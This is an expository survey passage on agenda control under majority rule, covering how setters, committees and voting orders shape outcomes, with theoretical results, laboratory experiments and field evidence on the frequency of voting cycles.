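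A majority would still prefer some other budgets. Members 1 and 3 both prefer (0.7, 0.4) to (1, 0) because it is closer to their ideals (0.81 instead of 1 for member 1, and 1.37 instead of 1.73 for member 3). But nobody may propose it, because it changes spending on both schools and roads. If the two changes are proposed separately, both fail. Members 2 and 3 vote against reducing the schools increase to 0.7, and members 1 and 2 vote against spending 0.4 more on roads.

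The rule also limits a setter who makes all the proposals herself. If voters are sincere, a proposal can pass only if it brings one of the two budgets closer to its median, so the outcome cannot be farther from (1, 0) than the default was. From the default of (1, 0.58), the setter cannot change the schools budget at all, and she can get a cut in the roads budget of at most about 0.57. In the four-vote sequence, the rule would have allowed her first proposal but not her second or third, which changed both budgets at once.

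The outcome depends heavily on how the group divides the decision into issues. Suppose it votes first on the total increase and then on how much more schools should get than roads. The members want total increases of 0, 2 and 2.73 million, so the median is 2. They want schools to get 0, 2 and −0.73 million more than roads, so the median is 0. The outcome is now (1, 1), which gives roads a million more than the first division did.

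On the plane, this second division turns the axes by 45 degrees. Turning them by 120 degrees gives (1.5, 0.87), the midpoint between the ideals of members 2 and 3, just as (1, 0) is the midpoint between those of members 1 and 2. Whoever chooses the axes can therefore choose which two members get a compromise midway between their ideals.

The effect of this choice is limited, however. Feld and Grofman (1988), in *Majority rule outcomes and the structure of debate*, prove that with m issues at right angles to one another, the outcome is always within √m yolk radii of the yolk's centre. The outcome lies where m perpendicular median lines (or planes) meet, and each of these passes within one yolk radius, r, of the centre, so the outcome's squared distance from the centre is at most mr². For the budget committee the limit is 0.82 million, and the outcomes are all between 0.42 and 0.58 million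 from the centre, whichever way the axes point.

Feld and Grofman give the example of a university department hiring a professor. The department could decide first on seniority and then on whether it wants a theorist or an empirical researcher, or first on political outlook and then on whether to favour big questions or applied work. Both pairs of issues might describe the candidates equally well but lead to different hires. Feld and Grofman suspect this explains some of the apparently irrational haggling over procedure in faculty meetings. They still recommend voting on one issue at a time, partly because this always selects the unbeatable option if there is one. If there is none, members are unlikely to notice that a majority would prefer some other package.

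The group must fix the issues in advance. Any proposal moves the outcome along some straight line, so a setter who could redefine the issues before each vote could describe every proposal as a change on a single issue. All four of her votes in the budget example would then be allowed.

### When one issue depends on another

In the budget example, each member's preferred spending on roads is the same however much schools get. Often it isn't. Suppose a town is considering a new school and a new road, and nobody wants a school without a road. The three members rank the four possibilities as follows:

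| Member | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | neither | road only | school only |
| 2 | neither | road only | both | school only |
| 3 | road only | both | neither | school only |

Suppose members look ahead and vote on the school first. If they approve it, they will also approve the road. If they reject it, members 1 and 2 will reject the road. The first vote is therefore a choice between both projects and neither, and members 1 and 3 choose both. If the road comes first, approving it leads to the road alone, because members 2 and 3 will then reject the school. Rejecting the road leads to neither project. Members 1 and 2 prefer neither to the road alone, so the town builds nothing. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore determine whether the town builds both projects or neither.

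*Majority Voting in Multidimensional Policy Spaces* (De Donder, Le Breton and Peluso, 2010) compares voting in a fixed order with a method developed by Gerald Kramer and by Shepsle, in which members vote on each issue as if the other were already settled. Under this method, an outcome is stable if a majority supports each part of it given the rest. In the town example, the only stable outcome is to build neither.

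Separate votes can also trap a group in an outcome that every member likes less than another. If all three members most wanted both the school and the road, but would rather have neither than only one, each would vote against the school if they expected the road to fail, and against the road if they expected the school to fail.

The order of votes can matter even when members judge statements instead of ranking options. Christian List showed this in 2004 for groups that vote on logically connected propositions, with earlier decisions binding later ones. Suppose everyone agrees that the town should build a school if and only if it needs one and can afford one. Member 1 thinks both are true, member 2 thinks the town needs a school but can't afford one, and member 3 thinks it can afford one but doesn't need it. One majority believes the town needs a school and another believes it can afford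 one, but a majority opposes building it.

If the chair first holds votes on whether the school is needed and whether it is affordable, the group says yes to both and is committed to building. If she starts with whether to build, the group says no. It then accepts whichever of the other two statements comes next and must reject the last one to stay consistent. The chair can therefore get the school built or have the group declare it unnecessary or unaffordable, even though each member's own opinions are consistent.

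### Keeping an issue off the agenda

A setter can also influence which issues come up. Barberà and Gerber (2017), in *A Shut Mouth Catches No Flies*, study groups in which any member can put an issue on the agenda and issues that nobody raises stay undecided. Members anticipate how raising one issue will lead others to raise more.

In one example, three members of a society can nominate two candidates. If only one candidate stands, a majority elects that candidate. If both stand, there are four possible results, three of which form a majority cycle, so the result depends on the order of voting. Suppose the order leads to the rejection of both candidates. If someone nominates candidate 1, a member who strongly opposes that candidate will nominate candidate 2 so that both lose. If someone nominates candidate 2, another member will nominate candidate 1 for the same reason. All three members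 would rather have no nominations than see both candidates rejected, so nobody nominates anyone.

Under either of two other voting orders, one member would get her favourite result if both candidates stood, so both end up on the ballot. A chair who controls only the order of votes can therefore determine whether the society considers any candidates, without refusing any nominations.

Barberà and Gerber prove that almost any set of issues can stay off the agenda in this way, given suitable preferences, under either the amendment procedure or a separate vote on each issue with a fixed quota. With separate votes, however, a group never leaves out exactly one issue, because someone on the winning side would raise it and nobody could retaliate by raising another. All the issues come up if every member thinks that leaving an issue open is almost as bad as losing on it, and the voting rule never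 selects an option that everyone likes less than another available one.

### Offers that members cannot amend

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published the standard model of a take-it-or-leave-it offer in 1978 and later tested it on school budget referendums in Oregon. The setter makes one proposal on a single issue, and if the voters reject it, the default stays in force.

Suppose five members have ideal spending levels of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the default is 2, and the setter's ideal is 9. The median member, at 5, is 3 away from the default, so she accepts anything up to 8. The members at 6 and 7 also prefer 8 to 2, so the setter proposes 8 and it passes. If the median member rejected offers that were only as good as the default, the setter would propose slightly less. Gersbach and Valkanova use the same calculation for the last round of their procedure, in which the proposer can go as far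 from the median as the default is, on the opposite side.

The setter does better when the default is worse for the median member. The table compares the outcome with the one reached when the setter can decide only whether to open the subject, and members can then amend her proposal until they reach the median.

| Default | Outcome if members cannot amend | Outcome if members can amend |
|---|---|---|
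| 0 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 12 | 9 | 12 |

At a default of 7, the setter makes no proposal, because the members would accept only changes that she dislikes. At a default of 12, she and all five members would prefer 9. But if members can amend her proposal, she expects them to change it to 5, which she likes less than 12, so she makes no proposal. A ban on amendments can therefore help the members as well as the setter.

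### Committees that get the last word

Many legislative committees can refuse to send a bill to the full assembly but cannot stop the assembly from amending the bills they do send. Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, asked why US congressional committees were so influential despite this. Members could, for example, force a bill out of a committee by petition, but they rarely did, and such bills rarely became law.

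Their explanation is that the committees could also block a bill at the end. In the budget example, suppose member 3 is the committee and the default is (0.75, 1.30). The table shows how far each budget is from the members' ideals.

| Budget | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (0.75, 1.30) | 1.50 | 1.80 | 0.50 |
| Committee's bill (1.10, 1.40) | 1.78 | 1.66 | 0.35 |
| Amendment A (1.00, 0.50) | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.23 |
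| Amendment B (1.10, 1.30) | 1.70 | 1.58 | 0.44 |

Members 2 and 3 prefer the bill to the default. But once the bill is before the assembly, members 1 and 2 can replace it with amendment A and pass that, which leaves the committee much worse off than if it had done nothing. A committee that expects this does not report the bill, even though a majority prefers it to the default.

Now suppose the committee can veto the final version and so restore the default. It would veto amendment A, so member 2 knows that voting for A means voting for the default. She likes the default less than the bill, so she votes against A. To an observer, she seems to be deferring to the committee's expertise. Member 1 still has a reason to propose A, because if member 2 votes sincerely, A passes, the committee vetoes it, and he keeps the default, which he prefers to the bill.

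The veto gives the committee only partial protection. The committee likes amendment B less than its own bill but more than the default, so it would accept B, and members 1 and 2 can adopt B without risking a veto.

In Congress, Shepsle and Weingast found this late veto in the conference committees that reconciled the House and Senate versions of a bill. From 1981 to 1983, almost all their members came from the committees that had handled the bill. They could refuse to agree, and if they did agree, each chamber could only accept or reject the result. About three-quarters of public laws never went to conference, but nearly all major bills did.

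The resulting stability can protect policies that are no longer popular. A policy that House and Senate negotiators have agreed on can last even if majorities in both chambers prefer the same alternative, as long as that alternative would make either group of negotiators worse off. An election that changes the chambers but not the negotiating committees may have no effect on policy. Krehbiel's *Sophisticated Committees and Structure-Induced Equilibria in Congress* extended Shepsle's theory to committees that pay more attention to what other members want.

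### A final vote against the default

Under a simpler rule, the winner of the earlier votes must beat the default in a final vote to be adopted. The outcome is then either the default or an option that a majority prefers to it.

On a single issue with Euclidean preferences, the outcome can therefore be no farther from the median than the default was. With several issues, it can be at most 2r farther from the centre of the yolk. Without a final vote, the limit is 4r under a fixed amendment agenda, and there is no limit if voters are sincere. In the budget example, all three members would reject the setter's final budget of (−0.98, −2.86) in favour of the original default. The most she could cut from roads is about 0.57 million.

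The rule also helps when members are dividing a fixed sum. When the default gave three members 50, 50 and 0 million, a fixed agenda let the setter obtain 98 million for member 3. With a final vote, member 3 needs the support of one of the others, who will insist on at least 50 million, so he can get no more than 50 million himself. The remaining member may still lose everything.

It matters a lot that members vote directly between the result and the default. The successive procedure has no such vote, which is how members who looked ahead came to accept w even though they all preferred the default z. A separate confirmation vote between w and z would have stopped this.

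Second, the default in the final vote must be the policy in place before the whole series of proposals, because otherwise k successive bills can move the outcome 2kr farther out. Assemblies that pass many small bills on the same subject would need to compare the accumulated result with the original policy from time to time.

The final vote also helps anyone who likes the default, as in the school aid case, where the amended bill lost to having no bill. When the default is bad for voters, the setter can still choose from a wide range of proposals that would pass, as the table of take-it-or-leave-it offers shows.

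### Larger majorities and unanimity

If the rules fix the default, requiring more votes for a change reduces the setter's options. With a take-it-or-leave-it offer and a default of 2, the setter got 8 when she needed three of the five votes. If she needs four, the deciding member is at 4 and accepts nothing above 6. If she needs all five, the member at 3 decides and accepts nothing above 4.

Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that if n voters decide on m issues, a quota q greater than nm/(m + 1) guarantees an unbeatable option, provided that preferences are continuous and convex and the set of options is bounded. With a quota at or below that level, some preferences leave no option unbeatable. The quota must therefore exceed two-thirds of the voters with two issues and three-quarters with three.

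With Euclidean preferences, an unbeatable point exists above Greenberg's limit because the areas enclosed by the ideal points of each group of q voters all overlap. A point is unbeatable if and only if it lies in all these areas, because a group can improve on exactly the points outside its own area. Take any m + 1 of these groups. Each leaves out n − q voters, so together they leave out at most (m + 1)(n − q). When q is above Greenberg's limit, this is less than n, so at least one voter belongs to all m + 1 groups, and her ideal point lies in all their areas. By a theorem of Eduard Helly, if every m + 1 of a finite collection of convex sets in m dimensions share a point, then all the sets share a point. The areas are convex, so they all share a point, which is unbeatable.

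Suppose the budget committee has nine members, with three at each corner of the triangle. If a change needs six votes, any two blocs can pass it, so the setter has nearly complete control and can lead the committee wherever she could lead the original three members. If it needs seven, she needs a vote from every bloc, and no proposal can defeat any budget inside the triangle.

The protection also covers bad defaults. If the nine members start from (0, 0), the ideal point of the first bloc, the other six cannot change it under a quota of seven. Under unanimity, the extreme case, each successful change makes everyone better off, so no sequence of sincere votes can leave anyone worse off than at the start. But any one member who likes the default can keep it in place.

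Caplin and Nalebuff's 64% rule needs a smaller majority because it rests on stronger assumptions about voters. Suppose a very large number of ideal points were spread evenly over the budget triangle. A line through the centre parallel to one edge would then have five-ninths of the voters on one side and four-ninths on the other, the most unequal split that any line through the centre can produce. A proposal to replace the centre could therefore win at most about 56% of the votes. This maximum rises with the number of issues but never exceeds about 63.2%, so no proposal can defeat the centre under a 64% quota.

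If the voters were instead split equally among the three corners, two-thirds would support moving away from the centre, and a 64% rule would not prevent the move. The assumptions behind the 64% result exclude electorates divided into separate camps like this.

Greenberg's limit also shows why large majorities give little protection when a group is dividing money. Dividing a fixed sum among n people means choosing n − 1 amounts, since the last person gets whatever remains. The quota must then exceed n − 1, which means unanimity. This fits the earlier finding that in distribution problems, a quota short of unanimity delays an adaptive setter but doesn't stop her. More generally, *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties* notes that the instability of majority rule extends to all "non-collegial" rules, under which no single voter's consent is needed for every decision.

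### Sharing the right to propose

A group can also limit the setter by letting others propose. In Gersbach and Valkanova's model, proposers are chosen at random, and two rounds are often enough to reach the median on a single issue. After six rounds, the chance of reaching it is more than 96.8%, even for the less balanced distributions of opinion that their assumptions allow. The outcome can differ from the median only if every proposer before the last round comes from the same extreme of opinion. When proposers follow their best strategy, sincere voters and voters who look ahead choose the same winner in every round.

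In *Propose or Vote*, Hans Gersbach describes another approach, in which each member can make a proposal only by giving up her vote. If only one member proposes, her proposal takes effect. If several do, the group picks two of their proposals at random, and the members who did not propose vote between them.

The five members have ideal budgets of 10, 20, 40, 70 and 90 million. If only the median member proposes, the outcome is 40. If the member at 70 also proposes her ideal, she gives up her vote, and 40 still wins with the votes of the members at 10 and 20. If the member at 10 were the only proposer, the median member would gain by proposing 40, which would win with the votes of the members at 70 and 90.

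This is less reliable with an even number of members. Suppose four members want 10, 20, 80 and 90 million. If those at 10 and 90 propose their ideals, the other two split their votes, and a coin flip decides between 10 and 90 million. Neither proposer gains by withdrawing, because the other's proposal would then win, and the other two members cannot get a better result by making their own proposals. Gersbach suggests adding an artificial voter whenever the number of members is even. Together with a different way of voting on the proposals, this makes the median the only equilibrium.

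Gersbach and Valkanova leave open how quickly random proposers would reach the median in a small group that is unsure where it lies.

### Members can vote on the rules too

If rules determine outcomes, members who dislike the outcome have a reason to change the rules. Riker (1980), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, called institutions "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants". On this view, rules are themselves outcomes that some majority may want to replace. If members choose the rules by majority vote, and care only about the outcomes each rule produces, majority preferences over rules can cycle in the same way.

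The budget committee shows how. Suppose it has agreed to vote on one issue at a time, but still has to choose the axes. It considers turning them by 10, 40 or 70 degrees:

| Axes turned by | Resulting budget | Distance for member 1 | Distance for member 2 | Distance for member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | (1.27, 0.22) | 1.29 | 0.77 | 1.53 |
| 40 degrees | (1.17, 0.98) | 1.53 | 1.29 | 0.77 |
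| 70 degrees | (0.56, 0.52) | 0.77 | 1.53 | 1.29 |

Members 1 and 2 prefer 10 degrees to 40, members 1 and 3 prefer 70 degrees to 10, and members 2 and 3 prefer 40 degrees to 70. These majority preferences form a cycle, so someone who controls the order of votes on the rules can choose the axes, and through them the budget. Feld and Grofman similarly argue that committee jurisdictions create stability only while they are not up for a vote.

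Shepsle and Weingast acknowledged Riker's objection in 1981 but gave three reasons why rules last longer than it suggests. First, changing the rules usually takes more than a simple majority. The US Congress, for example, needs a special majority to suspend its rules, and if a simple majority were enough, the rules would not restrain that majority. Second, challenging the people in control is risky because they can punish a failed attempt, whereas McKelvey's model has no penalty for making a proposal. Third, a new rule normally has to beat the existing one, as the US Constitution had to beat the Articles of Confederation, so the limits imposed by a final vote against the default also apply to rules.

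These reasons weaken the objection but don't remove it. If the committee currently votes on schools and roads, with the outcome (1, 0), members 1 and 3 would still prefer to turn the axes by 70 degrees. Members also had to adopt the rule that requires a special majority for changing the rules, and they may be able to repeal it. The risk of punishment depends on who is in power, and it deters members who want to restrain an agenda setter as much as those who want to help her.

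The instability matters more when the competing rules lead to outcomes that are further apart. The three budgets in the table are 0.77 million apart, while the setter's four unrestricted votes moved the budget by almost 4 million. Feld and Grofman conclude that members may often do better to tolerate a slightly unfavourable division of the issues than to fight over it. Members have much more to lose in a vote on whether to restrict the setter at all.

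## What experiments and voting records show

A group's need for rules like these depends on how much power agenda setters have in practice. Laboratory committees offer the cleanest test of that power because experimenters set each outcome's value to each member, and so know in advance which options beat which. Elections and parliamentary votes involve decisions that people cared about, but researchers have to infer many of the voters' preferences.

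### A flying club chooses its aircraft

Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to decide how many aircraft to keep, and of what types. Earlier discussions had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. Members held strong, conflicting opinions about the rest, and the club would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda, which they used to steer the club's choice.

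One meeting cannot show that the agenda made the difference, since the club might have chosen the same fleet anyway. Plott and Levine (1978) therefore tested their ideas on laboratory committees in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*. They concluded that, within some range of circumstances, controlling the agenda alone seems to be enough to control a group's decision, but they did not know how wide that range is.

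With hundreds of options, an agenda needs questions that each remove many options at once, such as how large the fleet should be. The four-option example shows how such questions can steer a group's choice. Voter 1 ranks the options z, w, x, y, voter 2 ranks them x, y, z, w, and voter 3 ranks them y, z, w, x. Suppose the group first votes between two pairs of options, with each voter supporting the pair that contains her favourite, and then votes between the two options in the winning pair.

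| First question | Votes for the first pair | Votes for the second pair | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| w and z, or x and y | 1 | 2, 3 | x |
| w and x, or y and z | 2 | 1, 3 | y |
| w and y, or x and z | 3 | 1, 2 | z |

Three ways of asking the first question lead to three different outcomes, although the voters and the options stay the same.

A setter who uses this method has to guess how people choose between sets of options. Plott and Levine's model included three kinds of voter. One supports the set that contains her favourite, another avoids the set that contains her worst option, and the third compares the average values of the two sets. If all three voters in the example avoided their worst option, the first question in the table would lead to z instead of x.

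Communication among voters can also defeat the agenda-setter's plan. When the first question is "w and z, or x and y", voter 3 helps x win, the option she likes least. If she and voter 1 talked first, they could agree to vote for w and z, and everyone would then choose z over w. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) reports that the agenda's effect is clear in experiments that severely restricted communication among committee members, but that it is still unknown how widely the effect holds.

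### Whether people look ahead

Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, studied committees that voted on a fixed agenda of pairwise choices. Members voted sincerely at first, but more of them looked ahead to later votes as they gained experience. Repeating meetings with the same preferences encouraged this more than publicly announcing how many voters had each set of preferences.

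The finding matters to a setter because the result of an agenda can depend on whether voters are sincere or look ahead. From default z, the fixed agenda y, x, w gives her w in the first case but only y in the second. Eckel and Holt note that a setter in their setting can control the decision if she knows which kind of voter she faces. A standing committee that handles similar questions every year is closer to their experienced groups, while a body that meets once is closer to their beginners.

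Evidence on sophisticated voting in legislatures is mixed. Bjørn Erik Rasch found that members of the Norwegian parliament, which uses the successive procedure, very rarely gained anything by voting against their true preferences. James Enelow and David Koehler concluded that sophisticated voting occurs in the US Congress and that the way members use amendments encourages it. Bredereck and colleagues cite both studies. In *"Killer" Amendments in Congress* (1999), John Wilkerson examined amendments that members had accused one another of proposing in order to defeat a bill, and found that these amendments rarely, if ever, caused a bill to fail.

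The default's place in the voting order affects outcomes in the laboratory. In *Forward and Backward Agenda Procedures* (1986), Rick Wilson compared two kinds of committee. One started with the default and put each new proposal to a vote against the current winner. The other collected the proposals first and voted on the default last. The second procedure favoured the default, as theory predicts.

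### Committees without a setter

In most committee experiments, any member can make a motion. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (Fiorina and Plott, 1978) reports the best-known series. Committee members chose a point on a plane and earned money according to where it lay. Fiorina and Plott compared high stakes with low stakes, and groups that could talk with groups that could not. Members who could talk were allowed to say how they ranked the proposals but not how much money was involved.

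Fiorina and Plott tested the predictions of many theories. The most accurate was the core, the set of options that no other option can beat. When the core was empty, the results were still much more predictable than some theoretical work had suggested. High-stakes and low-stakes groups behaved quite differently, which led Fiorina and Plott to doubt that researchers can learn much about politics from unpaid experiments.

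Fiorina and Plott's footnotes also show how much the outcome can depend on when voting ends. Some earlier experimenters ended a session as soon as one motion had defeated five others. In Fiorina and Plott's first series, 24 proposals defeated at least five others and still did not become the final decision. Ending sessions by the earlier rule would have changed the outcome in 17 of 40 committees, assuming members behaved the same way. A chair who can choose when to adjourn can therefore influence the outcome even if she never makes a proposal.

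Later experiments qualified both findings. Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions under Alternative Procedural Rules*, found that the core predicted committee decisions fairly accurately under both simple majority rule and a closed rule, which restricts members' freedom to propose alternatives. McKelvey and Ordeshook were less convinced when there were few options, since their own vote-trading experiments had produced the core less than half the time. Mark Isaac and Plott had also seen groups fail to choose it, possibly because the chair had special powers. McKelvey and Ordeshook concluded that an unbeatable option is not the only thing that determines what a committee does.

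Jan Sauermann reused two of Fiorina and Plott's preference arrangements but had the same committees decide many times. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), he reports that outcomes moved away from the core as the sessions went on, and that behaviour did not differ noticeably when the core was empty. Members who meet repeatedly have reasons to share gains and return favours, which the theory leaves out.

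These results support the view that majority rule is fairly orderly when anyone can make proposals. They are consistent with McKelvey's theorem, which matters most when one person makes all the proposals.

### Setters with a monopoly

In *Bureaucratic Agenda Control* (1984), Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller tested whether a participant with sole control over proposals would impose her favorite of the outcomes a majority would accept, or would have to bargain. These agenda setters influenced the outcome, but the results looked more like bargaining. The models assume that voters accept any proposal that makes them slightly better off, but real people may reject an offer they consider greedy.

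Controlling a committee's structure can be more effective. In Plott and Merlob's experiments, reported in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, a designer assigned decisions to subcommittees and chose their chairs and voting rules. As theory predicted, the designer could steer the group's decision toward his own preferences, and the participants thought the process was fair. People who object to a greedy proposal may therefore not notice, or not mind, an arrangement of committees that has the same effect.

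Fischbacher and Schudy, who study reciprocity in sequential voting, point out that the scope for manipulation depends on what the chair decides and on what the members want. Some chairs choose the voting procedure or the options, while others have much less room to manipulate because they can only decide the order in which independent proposals come up. In that case no proposal displaces another, so the order matters mainly through its effect on how members treat one another in later votes.

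### School budgets in Oregon

The best-known field evidence comes from school budgets, where the take-it-or-leave-it model fits closely. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) followed William Niskanen's theory that officials try to maximise their budgets, and assumed a setter who wants the largest budget voters will accept. The model therefore predicts that a lower default leads to higher spending.

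Romer and Rosenthal tested this prediction in Oregon, where school districts could raise a certain amount in taxes without a vote but needed voters' approval for anything above it. If voters rejected the school board's budget, the district had to fall back on that base amount, which in some districts was too small to keep the schools open. In *Median Voters or Budget Maximizers* (1982), they found that spending was higher where a rejected budget could close the schools, after allowing for other differences between districts.

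A simple median voter theory does not predict this, because the fallback would make no difference if boards proposed what the median voter wanted. The evidence has two weaknesses. Districts with a very small base may differ from the others in ways that the researchers could not measure. Boards could also hold another vote after a defeat, so a voter who expected a smaller budget next time had some reason to reject the first one. The 1978 model leaves out repeated votes and assumes that the setter knows exactly what voters will accept.

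### Committee chairs in Congress

Chairs of congressional committees have much more influence over which bills go forward than other members do. Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler measured the effect in *Congressional Committees, Legislative Influence, and the Hegemony of Chairs* (2018). Capable legislators are more likely to become chairs, so Berry and Fowler followed the same members as they gained and lost positions instead of simply comparing chairs with other members. Joining a committee added little to a member's legislative influence, but becoming its chair added a great deal.

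This is good evidence that control over the agenda is valuable, but it does not show that chairs use voting cycles to steer the House. A chair who let through only her own bills would also succeed more often, even if all the options lay on one line. Her extra staff and standing may help too.

### Riker's cycles and Mackie's objections

William Riker believed that cycles were common in politics and that skilful leaders exploited them. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he argued that election results therefore cannot be read as the will of the people. Peter Ordeshook and Thomas Schwartz similarly described legislative decisions as "at the mercy of elites who control agendas". Riker's evidence was mostly historical. Besides the school aid bill of 1956, he discussed the presidential election of 1860 and the Wilmot Proviso of 1846, a proposal to ban slavery in any territory gained from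 Mexico.

Voting cycles are hard to prove because a legislature almost never votes on every pair of options. In 1956, the House adopted Powell's amendment by 225 votes to 192 and then rejected the amended bill by 224 to 194. A cycle also requires that a majority preferred the original bill to no bill, which Riker had to infer from what he thought each group of members wanted.

John Gilmour disputes that inference in *The Powell Amendment Voting Cycle: An Obituary* (2001). He argues that the federal school aid bill would have failed even without Powell's amendment. If so, a majority preferred no bill to either version, so there was no cycle and the amendment did not kill the bill.

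Gerry Mackie made the same kind of argument about Riker's other cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003). He used the historical record to challenge the rankings Riker had assigned to different factions, and concluded that almost all the published examples of political cycles are mistaken. The Wilmot Proviso shows why the dispute is hard to settle. Riker's cycle depends on how a few groups of congressmen ranked outcomes they never had to compare in a vote, and moving one group's second choice to third place can remove the cycle.

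Mackie's book greatly weakens Riker's claim that cycles have shaped much of American history. It is less informative about how often cycles occur unnoticed. Mackie can show that the evidence for a supposed cycle is poor, but the gaps in the record that weaken the evidence also make it hard to rule the cycle out.

Voting records occasionally provide direct evidence of a majority cycle. When a popular initiative in Switzerland faces a counter-proposal, the ballot can ask voters to compare each proposal with the status quo and the two proposals with each other, which covers all three pairs. Daniel Bochsler showed in *The Marquis de Condorcet Goes to Bern* (2010) that the three majorities formed a cycle in a 2004 vote in the canton of Bern.

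### Counting cycles

Surveys of ranked ballots and opinion data suggest that cases like Bern are unusual. *On the Empirical Relevance of Condorcet's Paradox* (Adrian Van Deemen, 2014) combines 37 studies covering 265 elections, and 25 of the elections (9.4%) contained a cycle. The true share is probably lower, because researchers who find a cycle have more reason to publish it.

Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann avoided that problem in *Modeling the Outcomes of Vote-Casting in Actual Elections* (2012) by using every suitable ballot in a large collection. They extracted 883 three-candidate contests from 84 elections run by the Electoral Reform Society in Britain, with between 350 and 1,957 voters each. Cycles appeared in 0.7% of the contests, compared with the roughly 8.8% expected from random rankings.

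Andrew Myers, who runs a free online voting service, analysed 10,354 of its non-political polls in *The Frequency of Condorcet Winners in Real Non-Political Elections* (2024). His figures depend strongly on the size of the group:

| Votes cast | Polls with a cycle |
|---|---|
| At least 10 | 17% |
| At least 100 | 2.1% |
| At least 300 | 1.2% |

If rankings were random, the share would rise slightly with the number of voters. It fell instead, which suggests that these populations had a real majority favourite, though a small group of voters can lack one by chance. The first row is the most relevant to committees because they are small.

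### When agenda control is typically impossible

Bredereck and colleagues asked directly how often a setter could change the result. They used PrefLib, an online library of real rankings that researchers have donated, and took all 135 sets of complete rankings with an odd number of voters. The number of voters ranged from 5 to 14,081. There were three options in 56 sets, four in 52, and between 7 and 242 in the remaining 27. For each set, they worked out how many options a setter could make win by choosing the order of the votes, assuming that voters were sincere. They then left out the original winner and calculated the share of the other options that could win:

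| Procedure | Three or four options | Five or more options |
|---|---|---|
| Successive | 15.7% | 8.1% |
| Amendment | 0.0% | 3.5% |

These are averages over all the sets. In the typical set, the setter had no alternative, and Bredereck and colleagues conclude that successful agenda control is very rare.

With sincere voters, a setter can change the winner under the amendment procedure only if no option beats all the others. The zero for that procedure therefore implies that each of the 108 sets with three or four options had an option that beat all the others, since a single exception would have raised the average to at least 0.6%. Some of the sets with four options may still have had a cycle among the other three, but it could not change the winner. The successive procedure does worse because it can reject an option that beats all the others, as the opening example with the agenda A, B,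 C showed.

Coalitions of voters could not easily change the results either. Bredereck and colleagues calculated the smallest number of additional voters needed to make some other option win. With nine or more options, that number averaged about 39% of the original electorate under both procedures.

The data are limited as evidence about politics because many PrefLib rankings, such as the film rankings derived from Netflix ratings, did not come from people settling a dispute. People rating films don't have the opposing interests of a group dividing a budget.

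### Options that nobody has written yet

A more basic limit is that the options in these data are fixed, so the setter in the calculation can only reorder them. The setter in McKelvey's theorem can make any proposal.

Suppose a researcher had records of the budget committee's preferences over the centre of the triangle, at (1, 0.58), and the three members' ideal budgets. The centre beats each ideal budget by two votes to one, because only the member whose ideal it is prefers it to the centre. The researcher would record the centre as unbeatable and find no scope for agenda control under the amendment procedure.

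The setter can now add one budget of her own, (1, −0.5), which beats the centre with the votes of members 1 and 2. Members 1 and 3 prefer member 1's ideal to the new budget, and members 2 and 3 prefer member 2's ideal to it. By choosing what to propose last, she can get her own budget or either of those two ideals, both of which had lost to the centre. Adding this one budget lets her manipulate a vote that was previously safe, even though no member's preferences have changed.

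Counts of observed cycles therefore understate the power of a setter who can draft proposals, particularly when decisions have several parts. Setters have the least freedom in ballots with a few candidates, because they cannot create new candidates at will, and the most with budgets and long bills, where the drafter can change many details. Voting records also contain only the options somebody put forward, and a setter who finds a route to her favourite outcome has no reason to call the extra vote that would reveal the cycle.

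The rarity of cycles is still evidence about the voters. If most people's rankings fit roughly on one line, the yolk is likely to be small along the other issues, and a setter needs many successive votes to move the outcome far.

### Why so much stability?

In a 1981 article, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why legislatures pass laws and then leave them alone if almost every proposal can be beaten. He had argued in 1967 that with many voters, cycling would occur only in an area in the middle of opinion too small to matter much. In the later article, he put more weight on vote trading, in which members support one another's projects and build a package that most of them want to keep.

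Vote trading only partly explains why outcomes are stable. Any package can lose to another that leaves out some members and gives their share to the rest, and members often cannot enforce a bargain. The usual alternative explanation is that rules prevent the proposals that would upset an outcome, although Riker objected that members can vote on the rules too.

A requirement that two chambers approve each law is an example of such a rule. Bottom, Eavey and colleagues ran experiments with forty six-person groups, and in *The Institutional Effect on Majority Rule Instability* they argue that this requirement makes an unbeatable option more likely. Suppose the budget committee is one chamber, and a second chamber has three members who each want 5 million more for schools than their counterparts in the first. If all six voted together and a proposal needed four votes, every budget could be beaten.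 If a proposal needs two votes in each chamber, nothing can beat a budget that adds between 2 and 5 million for schools and nothing for roads. Cutting the schools budget would lose the votes of two members of the second chamber, raising it would lose the votes of two members of the first, and changing only the roads budget would please at most one member of each.

In *Equilibrium Results in Committee Settings* (1987), Roberta Herzberg and Rick Wilson find that attaching even a quite small cost to each further step in a sequence of votes can make some outcomes stable. They expect such cases to be common in real institutions. The same happened in the budget example when members ignored improvements of less than 0.16 million.

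Others have suggested that legislators' opinions are simpler than the theorems assume. In *Congress*, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal (1997) analysed two centuries of roll-call votes and found that a single left–right dimension accounts for more than 80% of members' individual votes. This would explain a good deal of stability, but the figure partly depends on the agenda. If party leaders mostly bring up bills that divide the parties, votes will line up along one dimension even if members hold more varied opinions on matters that never reach the floor.

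### Talking before voting

Discussion may change preferences and make cycles less likely by leading people to agree on what the dispute is about, for example that it is mainly a choice between lower taxes and better services, even if they still disagree on the best answer. They can then place the options on a common line, and Black's theorem guarantees an option that no majority wants to replace.

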